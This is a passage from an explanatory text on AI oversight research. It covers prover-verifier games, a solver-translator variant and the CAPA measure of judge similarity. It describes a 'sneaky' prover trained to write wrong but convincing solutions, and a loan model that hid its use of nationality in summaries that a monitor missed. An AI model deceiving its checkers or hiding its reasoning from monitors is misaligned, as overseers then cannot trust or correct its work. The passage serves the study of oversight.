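### Training for answers that people can check

Another approach lets the system find its own answer but rewards it for presenting that answer in a form a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds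 to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. (This verifier is a judge that learns from examples, so it is less dependable than a measurement or a proof checker.) The game runs in rounds:

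- The verifier trains on solutions with known answers and learns to predict which are correct.
- The prover trains in two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In its "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
- The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's next round of training.

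In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. A verifier that accepts this solution in one round is given it marked wrong in the next, so the prover has to mislead it in a different way.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find tricks that worked. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions more accurately and faster. By the end, they could judge its solutions about as well as those it wrote before training. In the main human test, 75 people made about 16,000 judgments. In a smaller pilot study, people became worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions, but Kirchner and colleagues think that study may have been flawed.

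The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained on correctness alone. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained on correctness alone.

The game depended on known answers. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, its accuracy could fall below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the resulting mistakes generally delayed this collapse, but the researchers had no good evidence that it made solutions easier for people to judge. They didn't test whether a prover trained on problems with known answers still writes solutions that are easy to check when the answers are unknown, which is the case that matters most for unfamiliar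 solutions. School mathematics also has standard methods, so every problem has a clear explanation, but a strategy that depends on many small effects may not have one.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another explain it. Kim and Lee built such a system using smaller models. They trained a solver only to be correct, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions for the verifier while keeping the final answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the original game.

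These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Training penalises the translator for changing the solver's answer, and the translator kept that answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was bound to be almost the same as the solver's. Kim and Lee also acknowledge that the original game may have done badly because their prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. The important question is whether the translations are easier to check. The researchers thought they became shorter and better structured, but didn't test them on people.

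A translator that keeps only the final answer may also replace the solver's argument with a different one. In mathematics this is harmless, because any valid argument is enough. But if an AI system recommends a drug for one reason and the translator gives doctors another, the doctors might watch for the wrong side effects.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

The verifier in these games was also an AI system, as was the grader of tests in Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment. Overseers will rely on such judges more as AI output grows, so it is important to know whether a judge's mistakes are independent of the solver's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of this called CAPA.

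Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA counts only the agreement beyond what chance would produce. For multiple-choice questions with *k* options, suppose two models give the correct option average probabilities of *p*₁ and *p*₂. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, their expected agreement would be

*E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*k* − 1).

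If their actual agreement is *O*, the similarity score is

κ = (*O* − *E*)/(1 − *E*).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly and always give a definite answer. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/4 = 0.65. If they actually agree on 79% of the questions, κ is 0.14/0.35 = 0.4. That could happen if they were both right on 70% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 9%. Independent models would give the same wrong answer on 1%. When a model isn't certain, CAPA uses the probabilities it assigns to all the options.

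Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge, without an answer key, whether written answers from 39 models were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

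This can happen without favouritism in the human sense, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on what it knows. If it shares the solver's mistaken belief, the wrong answer will look right to it. Choosing a judge from another company doesn't necessarily solve this. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed since. If it continues, adding more judges will help less, because extra judges, like extra human reviewers, can't correct a mistake they all share.

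Different knowledge is useful in training too. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already practised the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, surpassing the smaller models' 79.2%. They gained more when they and the smaller models had made different mistakes at the start. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. This result and the one about judges are both correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that nobody yet has a good way to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

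A judge can also be too weak to follow the work. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, verifiers worked well when they had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they can't rule out that poor tuning caused the problems at both extremes.

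A useful judge must therefore be able to follow the solution and have different blind spots from the solver. An overseer could use CAPA to look for such a judge, but the measure needs questions with a fixed set of options, and two models that make different mistakes on exam questions might make the same mistakes on a new kind of engineering design. Adding a check that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion is safer. In the loan experiment, the monitor and the model it watched were both versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the monitor missed the code in the summaries. Farquhar and colleagues showed that the model was using nationality by changing only that detail in the applications and measuring the effect.
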